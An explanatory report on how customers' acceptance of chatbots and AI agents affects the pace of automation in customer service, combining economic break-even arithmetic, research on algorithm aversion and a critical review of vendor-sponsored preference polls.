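# Customer acceptance of bots and the pace of automation in service work

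## Why the customer matters when a service job is automated

Service work is work one person does for another, such as cutting hair, selling a ticket or sorting out a wrong bill over the phone. Firms have automated parts of it for decades with cash machines, phone menus and self-checkout tills. Language models, AI systems that can hold a conversation in ordinary words, now let firms automate the talking as well. How far this goes depends on what the machines can do and what they cost, as in a car plant, but in service work it also depends on the customers, because they have to deal with the machine.

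The economist Victor Fuchs (1965), in *Implications for Economic Analysis*, called the consumer of a service "a cooperating agent in the production process". A bank is less productive if its customers fill in their deposit slips wrongly, a doctor depends on how well the patient describes the illness, and supermarket shoppers do some of the work themselves. A car plant, by contrast, is no less productive if the people who buy its cars drive badly.

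A carmaker can replace a welder with a robot without the buyer's consent because the buyer sees only the car, but a bank that replaces a phone clerk with a machine changes what the customer gets during the call. The customer can hang up, keep asking for a person, or move to another bank. Customers also help produce the service, so the machine will perform worse if they stay on the line but give grudging, incomplete answers.

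In 1978, the operations researcher Richard Chase argued that a service firm can come closer to peak efficiency when it has less customer contact, which he measured as the percentage of the total service time for which the customer has to be present. Clerks in a back office can process cheques much as a factory processes parts. At the counter, customers arrive when they like and want different things. The person serving them is also "in fact part of the product", as Chase (2010) put it in *Revisiting "Where Does the Customer Fit in a Service Operation?"*, so removing that person changes the product.

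Self-service fitted the theory badly, as Chase admitted. A cash machine is efficient even though the customer is present throughout, partly because customers do the work themselves. *Customer‐employee substitution*, a study of self-service petrol pumps in the United States, lists other examples of such work, including cash withdrawals, airport check-in and ordering on restaurant tablets. Self-service only works if customers are willing to do these tasks.

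Marketing textbooks call this "inseparability" and list it among the traits that distinguish services from goods. Vargo and Lusch, in *The Four Service Marketing Myths*, object that such lists are left over from thinking about factories. The line between services and goods is not sharp. An accountant can prepare a tax return overnight, and the client may never learn how much of it a program did. Customer acceptance matters where the customer deals directly with the person or machine doing the work.

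### The machines customers meet

A bot is any automated system that deals directly with a customer. The oldest kind still in wide use is the phone menu ("press 1 for billing"). Scripted chatbots match what a customer types to prepared answers. Kiosks take orders and payments, robots deliver parcels to the door, and a driverless taxi does the whole job of a driver.

The newest bots are AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk about them. (A human agent is a person employed to serve customers by phone, chat or face to face.) Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, describe AI agents that look up a customer's records, apply the firm's rules and then issue the refund, cancel the order or change the booking. These agents have to handle instructions like "exchange it if you have my size, otherwise give me my money back". They can also do more damage than a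 scripted chatbot, because a failure may mean cancelling the wrong order rather than just wasting the customer's time.

Voice agents do the same work over the phone. The benchmark *$\tau$-Voice* (2026) has 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. In some, the caller changes their mind halfway through, and many require the agent to hear a name, email address or order number correctly. Firms already use such agents on real calls. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) reports that the British telecom company began using one for selected broadband fault calls in autumn 2026 and kept human advisers available to callers.

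AI agents in late 2026 can do far harder tasks than this. The AI company Anthropic's newest public model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the results table on the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

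As bots become able to settle more requests, customers' willingness to use them matters more. The share of all requests that a bot takes off the human staff is roughly the share of customers who start with the bot multiplied by its resolution rate, which is the share of requests it settles without passing them to a human agent. In a survey that Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) ran for *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, customers recalled chatbots settling 34% to 42% of requests. Persuading ten more customers in every hundred to start with the bot saves the staff no requests if the resolution rate is zero, four if it is 40%, and nine if it is 90%.

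### Exposure, adoption and replacement

Forecasts about AI and jobs often conflate exposure, adoption and replacement. A task is exposed if a machine could do it or greatly speed it up. Adoption means that a firm uses the machine for the task. Replacement means that someone loses their job.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* starts from ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task in an occupation. It then checks which of those tasks appear in work-related use of the company's Claude models, counting automated use fully and use that only assists a worker as half. On the ratings alone, 90% of the work in office and administrative jobs is exposed, but Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) puts actual use at 38% of that potential. Customer service representatives have 70.1% of their work covered, second only to computer programmers. Yet Anthropic found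 no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find signs of slower hiring for those aged 22 to 25, though the drop was barely statistically significant.

Even the 70.1% figure records only that people somewhere used a model for these tasks. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) makes clear that we cannot tell from a usage record whether anyone has come to rely on the model, so the figure does not measure adoption in the full sense.

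Companies that adopt bots do not necessarily replace their workers. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of the 275 heads of customer service surveyed by the research firm Gartner had cut human agents because of AI. In Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), the figure was 20%, and 55% described steady staffing and a growing volume of requests. Partial automation, in which machines do some of the work and people do the rest, is more common so far. It can still shrink a workforce without dismissals, and 45% of the leaders in the newer survey reported a hiring freeze.

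*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, lists factors that can keep a capable machine from being used: costs, complementary investment, data, governance, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and the fit between the machine's output and the quality that later steps require. The list omits customers, which is reasonable for back-office work but not for call centres, where customers can slow automation in two ways. A firm may delay adopting a bot because it fears losing customers, though it has to weigh that fear against the savings. If it does adopt the bot, customers who insist on being transferred to a person keep human agents in work.

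### Why people refuse a bot

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and a stranded passenger refuses to talk to the bot. She may expect it to book her on the wrong connection. She may expect it to ask questions for ten minutes, fail, and put her in the queue for a human agent that she could have joined at the start. Or she may think it would rebook her quickly and correctly, but still want to speak to a person.

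Customers can object to a bot's results, to its process, or to its not being a person. These objections look identical to an observer, and a survey question such as "would you rather deal with a human?" combines them in one answer, but they have very different consequences for jobs.

Customers who object to bots because of poor results will stop objecting as bots improve, though perhaps with a delay, since people judge bots by the last one they used. If this is the main objection, customer resistance will decline as bots resolve a larger share of requests.

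Better bots would only partly overcome customers' objection to the process. A bot that fails less often sends fewer people to a second queue, but customers choosing a channel still face some chance of ending up there. Redesigning the process is the surer remedy. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models how customers choose between channels, distinguishes cold transfers, after which the customer has to start again, from more seamless warm transfers. Kagan and colleagues suggest shortening the wait for a live agent after a bot fails and being open about which requests the bot can handle. Firms could do most of this with the bots they already have.

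A more capable bot or a shorter queue may not reduce customers' wish to be served by a person, though that wish may fade as people get used to bots. If it is strong and customers will pay for it, some service jobs will survive however good the machines become. It also depends on customers knowing whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, so disclosing that a bot is a machine is a commercial question as well as an ethical one.

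Researchers can separate these objections in the laboratory. Kagan and colleagues had participants choose between a channel with a wait and a certain result, and one that started at once but might fail and send them to a second wait. Some participants saw the channels labelled as a live agent and a chatbot. Others saw no labels, and they too avoided the two-stage channel more often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance to enter a channel whose first stage may fail "gatekeeper aversion", and it can be mistaken for dislike of bots.

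In preliminary tests, the researchers then gave both channels the same process and performance and changed only the labels and visual cues. They detected no dislike of the chatbot. But when customers also faced a two-stage process with long waits, the chatbot label reduced uptake further. The objections can therefore reinforce each other, so a refusal rate probably won't divide into three separate parts that add up to the total.

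### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have studied a related question for longer, mostly with advice and forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

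In the strict sense, algorithm aversion means choosing a human over a machine that performs as well or better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also includes "softer" forms, in which people prefer the human without clear evidence about who performs better. The strict sense is more useful here because it excludes customers who sensibly avoid a bot that performs badly, such as a chatbot that settles four requests in ten.

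People also sometimes choose a machine over an equally good human, which is called algorithm appreciation. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites older experiments in which people agreed more with an argument when they believed it came from an "expert system" rather than a human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations, a mild tilt against AI that varies a good deal with the setting. MIT Sloan reports that another pooled analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment.

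Researchers still disagree about what causes the aversion, where it exists. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes the belief that humans are better at the task from a plain distaste for choosing a machine. Good evidence might change the belief, since it concerns results. Only the distaste is part of wanting to deal with a person. When Antoniou had people judge answers to economic questions, they did not systematically favour the human ones. Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, proposes that many of these findings reflect a bias towards people in particular domains, such as those where identity is at stake, rather than a general dislike of machines.

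### Four kinds of evidence

Much of the disagreement about customer acceptance of bots comes from comparing different kinds of evidence, mainly stated preference (what people say they would choose) and revealed preference (what they choose when time, money or a real purchase is at stake).

Surveys of stated preferences are cheap, and they can cover services that do not exist yet and the reasons for people's preferences. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, while worries about privacy made no independent difference. But respondents do not have to give anything up to get what they say they want. In Gartner's *Survey Finds 87% of Customers Say Companies Using GenAI for Customer Service* (2026), 87% of customers called a route to a human agent essential without having to wait twenty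 minutes for one. Survey questions about willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy, have the same limitation.

In paid-choice experiments, participants' choices have real consequences. Participants in the Kagan experiments sat through the waits they chose and earned money when the request went through. The method isolates one cause at a time, but the setting is somewhat artificial, which can bias the results. Aversion to the bot was slightly stronger when research assistants played the live agents in a real chat window than when participants saw only labels. Zehnle and colleagues, however, think that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

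In a field trial, a firm assigns real customers to a bot or a human agent, ideally at random, and compares the outcomes. Virgin Media O2's rollout is weaker evidence because the company plans to judge it by call monitoring and customer feedback, which cannot show how the same callers would have fared with a person. Records of ordinary choices fall between the two in strength. *Human or Robot?* (2025) uses package-level data on customers who could have either a person or a robot deliver their parcel. The choices are real, but no researcher controlled the circumstances in which customers made them.

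Market outcomes, such as employment, sales or a company's decision to rehire, have the highest stakes, but their causes are the hardest to identify. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that global call-centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters. Headcount would fall like this if customers had come to like bots, but also if they detested them and had nowhere else to go.

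## How customer reactions enter a firm's decision to automate

Customers' dislike of a bot changes a firm's staffing only if it costs the firm money. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the loss must be.

Suppose a company pays c_H each time a human agent handles a contact and c_B each time the bot does. The bot settles a share r of contacts (its resolution rate), and the rest escalate to a human agent, who costs c_H as before. If the company sends every customer to the bot first, the average contact costs c_B + (1 − r)·c_H. With human agents only it costs c_H, so the bot saves r·c_H − c_B. But the bot will annoy some customers enough that they leave. Let d be the added chance of losing a customer at each contact, and M the future profit the company would have made from that customer. Forcing everyone through the bot beats all-human service when

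r·c_H − c_B > d·M

In an invented example, a human contact costs $6, a bot contact costs $0.50, and a customer is worth $300. The bot settles 60% of contacts and passes the rest to a human, which saves $3.10 per contact. The company breaks even if the bot drives away one customer in every 97 contacts, or about 1.03%. This limit is looser than it may sound, because someone who contacts the company five times a year would have a 5% chance of leaving each year because of the bot.

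If the bot settles 90% of contacts, the saving rises to $4.90 and the break-even point to 1.63%. A better bot probably annoys fewer people, but the company can also lose more customers before forcing them to use it stops paying. The value of a customer matters more. If a customer is worth $30 instead of $300, forcing pays until the company loses about one customer in every ten contacts.

### Letting customers choose

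Most companies can also offer the bot alongside human agents and let customers choose. Say a share s take the bot and nobody leaves. The company saves s·(r·c_H − c_B), which is less than it would save by forcing everyone, but it keeps all its customers. Choice beats forcing when

d·M > (1 − s)·(r·c_H − c_B)

In the first example, if half the customers choose the bot, forcing customers to use it is the worse option once d exceeds about 0.52%. The table gives the thresholds for all three cases under the same assumption. The numbers are invented.

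| Bot settles | Customer is worth | Saving per contact | Forcing beats all-human service if d is below | Forcing beats choice if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $300 | $3.10 | 1.03% | 0.52% |
| 90% | $300 | $4.90 | 1.63% | 0.82% |
| 60% | $30 | $3.10 | 10.3% | 5.2% |

When customers can choose between a bot and a person, all-human service is rarely the best option. Offering the bot saves money as long as r·c_H is greater than c_B, which in this example means that the bot settles more than about 8% of contacts. This holds however much other customers dislike the bot, because they don't have to use it. Customer preference therefore often determines how much a firm automates, but not whether it automates at all.

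How far a firm automates makes a big difference to its staff. If a bot resolves 60% of the contacts it takes, human agents handle 70 of every 100 contacts when customers can choose between the bot and a person, and 40 when every customer must start with the bot.

A better bot can also lead a company to switch from letting customers choose the bot to forcing them to use it. Suppose d is 0.7%. If the bot resolves 60% of contacts, the company does best to offer a choice. At 90%, it does best to force customers, and the human agents' share falls from 70 contacts in 100 to 10. With a choice, it would have fallen only to 55. But customers might also be more willing to use the improved bot. If 80% chose it, offering a choice would again be the better policy, and human agents would handle 28 contacts in 100. Voluntary acceptance therefore removes much of the reason to force customers.

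### What a contact costs

*Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (Moncus, 2024) gives a median cost per contact of $1.84 for self-service and $13.50 for phone, chat and email with staff. At a 60% resolution rate, these figures imply a saving of $6.26 per contact and a break-even d of 2.1% for a customer worth $300. Moncus wrote the benchmark for Gartner, which sells advice to customer service departments. The figures are also costs per contact, and a customer who reads a help page and then phones makes two contacts for one request.

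Public auditors have no commercial interest in automation, but they have found that the agencies they audit lack the data to compare service channels. In *HMRC* (2024), Britain's National Audit Office told the tax authority to develop accurate data on the cost of resolving queries in each channel. HMRC could not tell whether its digital services had fully resolved a customer's query.

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the IRS expanded the chat tools in its collection service without measuring whether they worked. Officials credited the chatbots with reducing phone calls but had no analysis to support this. One record listed one employee as handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows three. Staff could also mark a live chat as resolved after only referring the taxpayer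 to another part of the IRS. With records like these, the agency can't reliably judge how well its chat tools work.

Bot costs may not stay low either. Gartner (2026) predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and companies to give bots more complex requests.

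Cost per resolution is c_B divided by r, and a bot saves money only if this is below c_H. Where an offshore agent costs less than $3, a bot at Gartner's price would lose money even if customers liked it. Compared with the $6 agent in the example, it would save $1.80 per contact, with a break-even d of 0.6%. Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst, told Customer Experience Dive that full automation would be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations". Gartner's figure is a forecast of vendors' prices four years ahead, so it deserves less weight than a measured cost.

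### Where the formula is too simple

A bot probably does better with willing customers than with unwilling ones, but the comparison between choice and forcing assumes it does equally well with both. People with simple requests are more likely to choose a bot, and people who avoid it may have good reason to. Suppose the bot settles 60% of requests from those who choose it but only 30% from the rest. Forcing the reluctant half to use it then saves $1.30 on each of their contacts, and choice is the better option once d exceeds about 0.22% instead of 0.52%. A company that runs a voluntary trial and applies the trial's resolution rate to everyone will overestimate the gain from forcing.

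The formula also assumes that the average cost of a human contact stays the same. If the bot takes the easy requests, the remaining ones take longer on average. The National Audit Office found that HMRC's calls had become fewer but longer, so the workload fell more slowly than the number of calls. Suppose the easy 60% of requests cost $4 each to handle and the hard 40% cost $9, which still averages $6. A bot that settles all the easy ones then saves $1.90 per contact, rather than the $3.10 the formula gives.

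Other omissions make forcing customers to use the bot look less profitable than it is. Some customers the bot fails will give up instead of asking for a human, which saves the firm the cost of serving them. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, modelled this for human call centres in which first-line staff can offer only limited compensation. Customers who want more have to push for a manager, and the hassle deters both minor and illegitimate claims, so the extra tier can make the firm more profitable. A bot with a low refund limit could have the same effect. If a quarter of the customers the bot fails give up, the saving in the first example rises from $3.10 to $3.70, before counting any refunds the firm avoids paying.

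Bots can also attract customers because they answer immediately and at any hour. *Customer Service Operations* models both this effect and customers' distaste for automation. In the model, each customer places one value on dealing with a live agent and another on dealing with a bot, dislikes delays and transfers, and may go elsewhere. The firm decides how many agents to employ, how well to train the bot, and whether agents should keep trying after a failed attempt or pass the request to an expert.

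In one numerical illustration, the firm's profit without a bot is at most 1.70 per period, with three agents who pass a request on after one failed attempt. Adding a bot and changing nothing else raises profit to 2.40. If the agents also keep working on each request until they solve it, the better service attracts more customers and profit reaches 2.70. The most profitable design, at 2.82, gives customers better service with only two agents and a bot that settles about 30% of its requests.

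The researchers tried twelve combinations of wages and bot costs. A mix of bot and front-line agents was best in eight, a bot without front-line agents in three, and agents alone in one. These are illustrations, not estimates for real firms. The researchers drew customers' values for agents and for bots from the same range, so a mix could be best even if the average customer didn't dislike bots, as long as customers differed and good bots were expensive.

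Economists have also included this preference in models of the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the possibility that people will always want humans to do some tasks. It finds that if this covers a quarter of tasks, and other goods substitute poorly for them, AI could still raise world output about tenfold. The paper assumes that share, whereas a firm can measure how many of its own customers choose the bot or leave.

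### Market power and switching costs

Customers are less likely to leave a firm if they have no better alternative or if switching is inconvenient. Buell, Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, followed 26,924 customers of an American bank for a year. Those who did more of their banking by self-service were no more satisfied than those who used tellers, but those who used online banking and online bill payment were more likely to stay. These services take effort to set up or learn, and a customer who switches banks has to start again.

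The researchers also compared the heaviest users of each channel. The bank kept 94.78% of those who favoured its online services and 91.80% of those who favoured cash machines and automated phone lines, which work much the same at every bank. Because satisfaction did not explain the difference, the researchers attribute it to switching costs. That is plausible, though people who already planned to stay may have been more willing to enter all their bills online. Buell and his co-authors advise firms to keep self-service available but optional, since customers who stay only because switching is hard may leave when it gets easier.

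Ham (2026), in *Pent-Up Defection Is Building. Innovation Offers a Way Out*, makes a similar argument about the American Customer Satisfaction Index. Complaints are rising while retention stays high, and he attributes the high retention to switching costs, fewer alternatives and more concentrated markets. Ham gives no figure for how many customers are waiting to leave. If he is right, a company that measures d in a three-month pilot will underestimate it, because annoyed customers will leave only when a better rival appears.

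Taxpayers can't leave, so a tax authority's d is close to zero and the formula favours forcing. HMRC closed its Self Assessment helpline for three months in 2023, which freed 350 staff, and judged the closure a success because it had not hurt tax returns or payments. In March 2024 it announced further restrictions and withdrew them a day later after criticism. Customers who can't leave can still complain to the press and politicians, and d·M does not include the harm from those complaints.

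The marketing researchers Roland Rust and Ming-Hui Huang reached related conclusions from data on more than 700 service companies. In the abstract of an ERIM talk, *Optimizing Service Productivity*, they argue that firms should seek the optimal level of productivity instead of the highest one. According to O'Reilly's summary of their work, high margins, high prices, low wages and low market concentration are reasons to put more weight on service quality. This agrees with the break-even rule, since high margins raise M, low wages reduce c_H, and low concentration gives customers other firms to switch to.

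Better technology raises the optimal level of productivity, as a higher r does here. The travel site Expedia raised its productivity by 15% between 2005 and 2010 without hurting customer satisfaction. The University of Maryland (2012) gives United Airlines as a cautionary example. Its labour productivity rose 32%, after which it had the industry's lowest satisfaction scores for three years and its passenger revenue fell 17%. An airline's revenue can fall for many reasons, so this case is weaker evidence than the data from the 700 companies.

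Competition can also increase automation. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms lose sales because laid-off workers have less to spend, not because customers dislike machines. A firm that automates keeps all of its payroll savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, and that fraction shrinks as the number of competitors grows. By contrast, when a customer leaves because of a bot, the firm that deployed it bears the whole loss. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) includes both effects, because human involvement makes a service more valuable to clients and each firm's payroll helps finance other firms' sales.

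Forcing customers to use a bot can be self-fulfilling, because each firm's best choice may depend on what its rivals do. Suppose d is 1.5% when competitors advertise that a person answers the phone, and 0.3% when none of them do. With the threshold at 0.52%, each firm does best to offer a choice if the others do, and to require the bot if the others require it. Two industries with identical bots and customers could therefore end up with very different numbers of human agents.

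Companies can also treat customers differently. If d is 2%, the company in the first example should require its $30 customers to use the bot and offer its $300 customers a person. Alternatively, it can charge customers to deal with a person. Buell and his co-authors report that in the early 2000s Hewlett-Packard charged $25 to $30 for each phone support case but nothing for online help, and the broker Charles Schwab charged twice as much for a trade by phone as for one online. Such charges increase the share of customers who choose self-service, although some may resent the charges and leave.

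A company may instead pass on part of its savings as lower prices. If a customer is worth $300, a discount of $1 per contact pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of losing the customer by more than a third of a percentage point per contact. That may be easy for a firm that wants to attract price-sensitive customers, but probably not for a private bank.

### Why firms move at different times

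Each company in this model switches policy abruptly, but an industry can change gradually. Suppose d is 0.7% at every company and half the customers would choose the bot. At a 60% resolution rate, forcing customers to use the bot is the best policy for companies whose customers are worth less than about $220. At 90%, the limit rises to $350, and companies between the two limits switch to forcing. Companies also differ in wages, rivals and types of request, so forced use will probably spread gradually as bots steadily improve, with no single date at which customers "accept" them.

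Firm size adds to the differences in how soon firms automate. MIT Sloan describes a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000, that could save $14,000 a year in labour by automating one task with computer vision, but the system would cost far more than that.

Customer preference usually decides only how far a firm automates, but fixed costs like these can make it decide whether the firm automates at all. Suppose a bot costs $200,000 a year to set up and maintain, on top of the 50 cents per contact. If every customer used it and none left the company, it would pay for itself at about 65,000 contacts a year. If only half were willing to use it, it would need about 129,000. A company with 100,000 contacts a year would therefore save money with the bot in the first case and lose money in the second.

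### The cost case for partial automation

Firms can also have reasons to keep human agents that have nothing to do with customers' wishes. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that more data, computing power and model size make AI systems more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can therefore cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, while the labour savings rise less steeply. A firm that minimises costs will improve its system until the next gain in accuracy costs more than the labour it saves, and leave the rest of the work to people. Depending on the task, this can mean full automation, partial automation or none.

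*Customer Service Operations* also assumes that the cost of training a bot rises faster than the bot's resolution rate. Raising that rate from 30% to 90% multiplies the training cost by about 17 under one of the paper's two cost curves and by 27 under the other.

Li and colleagues applied their framework to 420 computer vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts to set the accuracy each task needs. They found that individual firms could profitably automate work accounting for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. But when many firms share one system, those that adopt it typically automate most of the task. Vendors often sell the same customer service models to many companies, so cost may limit bots less than the 11% suggests. Next year's models may also routinely reach a level of accuracy that is expensive today.

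Li and colleagues take the amount of work as fixed, so customers in their framework never leave or ask for a person. In their account, firms keep some staff because of cost, but customers' preference for people can also lead to partial automation. When cost is the reason, human agents get the requests the bot can't settle, whereas when preference is the reason, they also get easy ones.

In the first example, when half the customers choose the bot, human agents handle 70 of every 100 contacts. No bot the firm was willing to pay for could have settled 40 of these. The bot could have settled the other 30, but those customers wanted a person. Even with a perfect bot, human agents would still handle 50 contacts if half the customers kept choosing them. Forcing everyone through the perfect bot would then save the firm money unless this drove away more than one customer per 109 contacts.

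## What customers say, what they choose and what they would pay

A company deciding whether to offer a bot or require one has to estimate how many customers would choose the bot and how many would leave because of it. The cheapest way to do this is to ask them. Software companies, research firms and call-answering services have published many polls, and in most of them a majority, ranging from 61% to 90%, say they prefer a person. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions.

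### Gartner's surveys

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, including people who buy for businesses. Half said that contact with a company is easier when it uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots that write their own replies. But 87% said a company using it must offer a way to reach a human agent. These views are compatible, since a customer may like using a bot for a delivery query but want a human agent when the parcel is lost.

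Gartner also asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds. The most common answer was being able to switch to a human agent. That option would do little for someone who wanted a person from the start, so many of these customers probably object to getting stuck with AI rather than to dealing with it at all.

In a later release from the same survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact. Gartner attributes the gap to bad past experiences. But part of the gap arises because the 49% were imagining a bot that the company had not offered them, and the 7% is a share of all customers, including those who had no bot to use. The usage rate among customers who could choose between a bot and a person would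 be a better test of acceptance.

Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. If people do as they say, this could delay the effect of better bots by years. Suppose 100 customers try a bot and it settles the requests of 60. The other 40 have a bad experience, and about 29 of them won't try a bot again. When the company later installs a bot that settles 90% of requests, those 29 don't use it. In practice, people are probably more willing to try again than they tell pollsters, especially when the alternative is a long queue.

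In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service (Gartner, 2024), a figure that is still widely cited. Customers may have become more accepting since then, but comparing this figure with the 50% who now find contact easier can't show that, because one question was about what companies should do and the other was about what happens when they do it. A person can find a chatbot convenient and still wish the company employed people instead.

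Respondents' worries in the older survey are more informative than the 64%. The top concern was that it would become harder to reach a person, followed by AI displacing jobs and then wrong answers. Difficulty reaching a person is an objection to the process, and wrong answers to the results. The worry about jobs concerns what happens to other people, so it is neither of these nor a wish for human company, and a more capable bot would make it worse.

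### How the question changes the answer

SurveyMonkey's *Customer service trends & statistics for 2026* reports that 79% of Americans "strongly" prefer a human to an AI agent, which is the most quoted number in the field. The company polled 2,017 US adults on 10 and 11 December 2025, using an online panel rather than a random sample. "Strongly" is almost certainly a mistake, because SurveyMonkey also reports that preference as 70% among women and 60% among men, and the total can't be higher than both. The 79% probably includes people with a milder preference. Another 8% preferred AI.

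Verint, which sells automation for customer service, surveyed 5,000 US consumers in early 2026. Ballard's *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* reports that 61% preferred human agents and 39% preferred AI. Those shares add up to 100%, so nobody is counted as having no preference. In SurveyMonkey's poll, 13% had no preference. In Lorikeet's *Consumer Attitudes Toward AI Customer Support* (2026), a poll of 1,083 people in eight countries, 68% preferred a human, 7% preferred AI and a quarter had no preference. Making indifferent people choose would account for some of the difference between 39% and 8%, but hardly all of it.

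Poll results differ more when the question is about automation that works. Of Verint's 61%, 69% said they would switch to automated self-service if it could fully resolve their issue. Together with those who already preferred AI, that makes about 81% who would use a working machine. But Gareiss, who runs the research firm Metrigy, reports nearly the opposite from a study of 503 consumers, in which 84.7% preferred a human and 80.1% still did when assured that the AI would resolve their issue. In a much larger poll by HubSpot and SurveyMonkey, of 15,000 consumers in seven markets, four in five also wanted human support even with the same outcome and the same wait, according to Customer Experience Dive.

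These results can be reconciled because Verint asked whether people would switch, while Metrigy asked which they would prefer. Someone who slightly prefers dealing with a person but doesn't much mind a machine can say both that they would switch and that they prefer a person. Which figure is more useful depends on what the company offers. If it offers a bot and a person on equal terms, even a slight preference is enough to decide the choice, and Metrigy's figure suggests that most customers would choose the person. If it offers only a bot, slight preferences matter little, and the 19% figure is a better guide to how many would resist.

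Metrigy's respondents may also not have believed the assurance. ITPro's *Your customers aren't keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced* reports that half of the consumers in a YouGov poll for the software firm Pega rarely or never got a successful outcome from AI alone. Eight in ten said they always or often did better when dealing only with a human. People with that experience compare the bots they have used with a competent person who answers the phone, and they can't know how good next year's bots will be.

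In an earlier SurveyMonkey survey, 90% of respondents preferred humans. Their reasons were that people understand their needs better, explain more thoroughly, offer more options and are less likely to frustrate them. A better bot could in principle do all of this. Lorikeet sorted the reasons given in its own poll and concluded that 86% concern capability, trust or context, which it regards as solvable. But the largest group, 40%, chose "I want someone who understands my situation". They might want someone who grasps the facts of their case, which software can do, or they might want sympathy from another human being. If all 40% meant sympathy, only 46% of the objections would be solvable.

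Preferences can also change quickly, in either direction. In March 2024, the customer service software company Callvu asked people whether they would try an AI assistant at once or wait for a live agent, and 14% chose the AI. When Callvu asked again in October, 37% did, according to Call Center Times. Verint found that preference for human agents rose 5% from 2025 to 2026, and 18% among people aged 18 to 34. That age group is also the keenest on automation that works, and 93% of those in it who prefer humans are willing to switch. Ballard says young people use bots the most and have been disappointed by them. This is plausible, but his company has a commercial interest in selling better bots.

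### Who pays for the polls

Many of these polls are marketing. Verint, Lorikeet, Pega and 8x8 all sell automation, yet in 8x8's British poll (2025) 83% preferred a real person and 4% a bot. AnswerConnect sells human receptionists, and 83% of the people in its poll also preferred a person. The sponsor's business therefore doesn't reliably predict the headline result, though its influence is clearer in the follow-up question.

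| Poll | Sponsor sells | Sample | Prefer a person | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballard (Verint) | Automation | 5,000 in the US, early 2026 | 61% | 69% of these would switch if self-service fully solved the issue |
| Lorikeet | AI support | 1,083 in eight countries, April 2026 | 68% | 44% choose AI over a 15-minute wait for a human |
| 8x8 | Contact-centre software | UK, published October 2025 | 83% | Over 30% more likely to use a firm that automates and cuts prices |
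| AnswerConnect | Human receptionists | 6,000 adults, October 2025 | 83% | 78% would pick the business where a human receptionist answers |
| Gareiss (Metrigy) | Research and advice | 503 consumers, 2025–26 | 84.7% | 80.1% even if AI would resolve the issue |

The sellers of automation asked about conditions that weaken the preference for a human, such as a working bot, a queue or a discount. AnswerConnect asked people to imagine three businesses with similar reviews, which left the receptionist as the only reason to choose between them. Both kinds of question are fair, but a reader who sees only one kind gets a lopsided picture.

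Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 US adults in a poll with no vendor behind it. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included the people who view AI most positively. The result fits Gartner's 87% and suggests that wanting the option of a person has little to do with disliking machines.

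Usage figures can overstate customers' acceptance of bots, whereas polls can understate it. A customer whose phone company has hidden its number will use the chatbot, and the company will count her as accepting it. YouGov found in 2025 that Britons use chatbots, apps and social media to contact businesses but rarely prefer them, and that most would rather phone or email.

### How long people would wait

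Customers' answers change a good deal when the question includes a wait. Lorikeet asked the same people whether they would rather wait 15 minutes for a human or get help from AI immediately. The share choosing AI rose from 7% to 44%, and 24 of those points came from people who had said they preferred a human. If nobody switched from AI to a human, about 44% still chose the human, so a 15-minute wait made the two options about equally popular.

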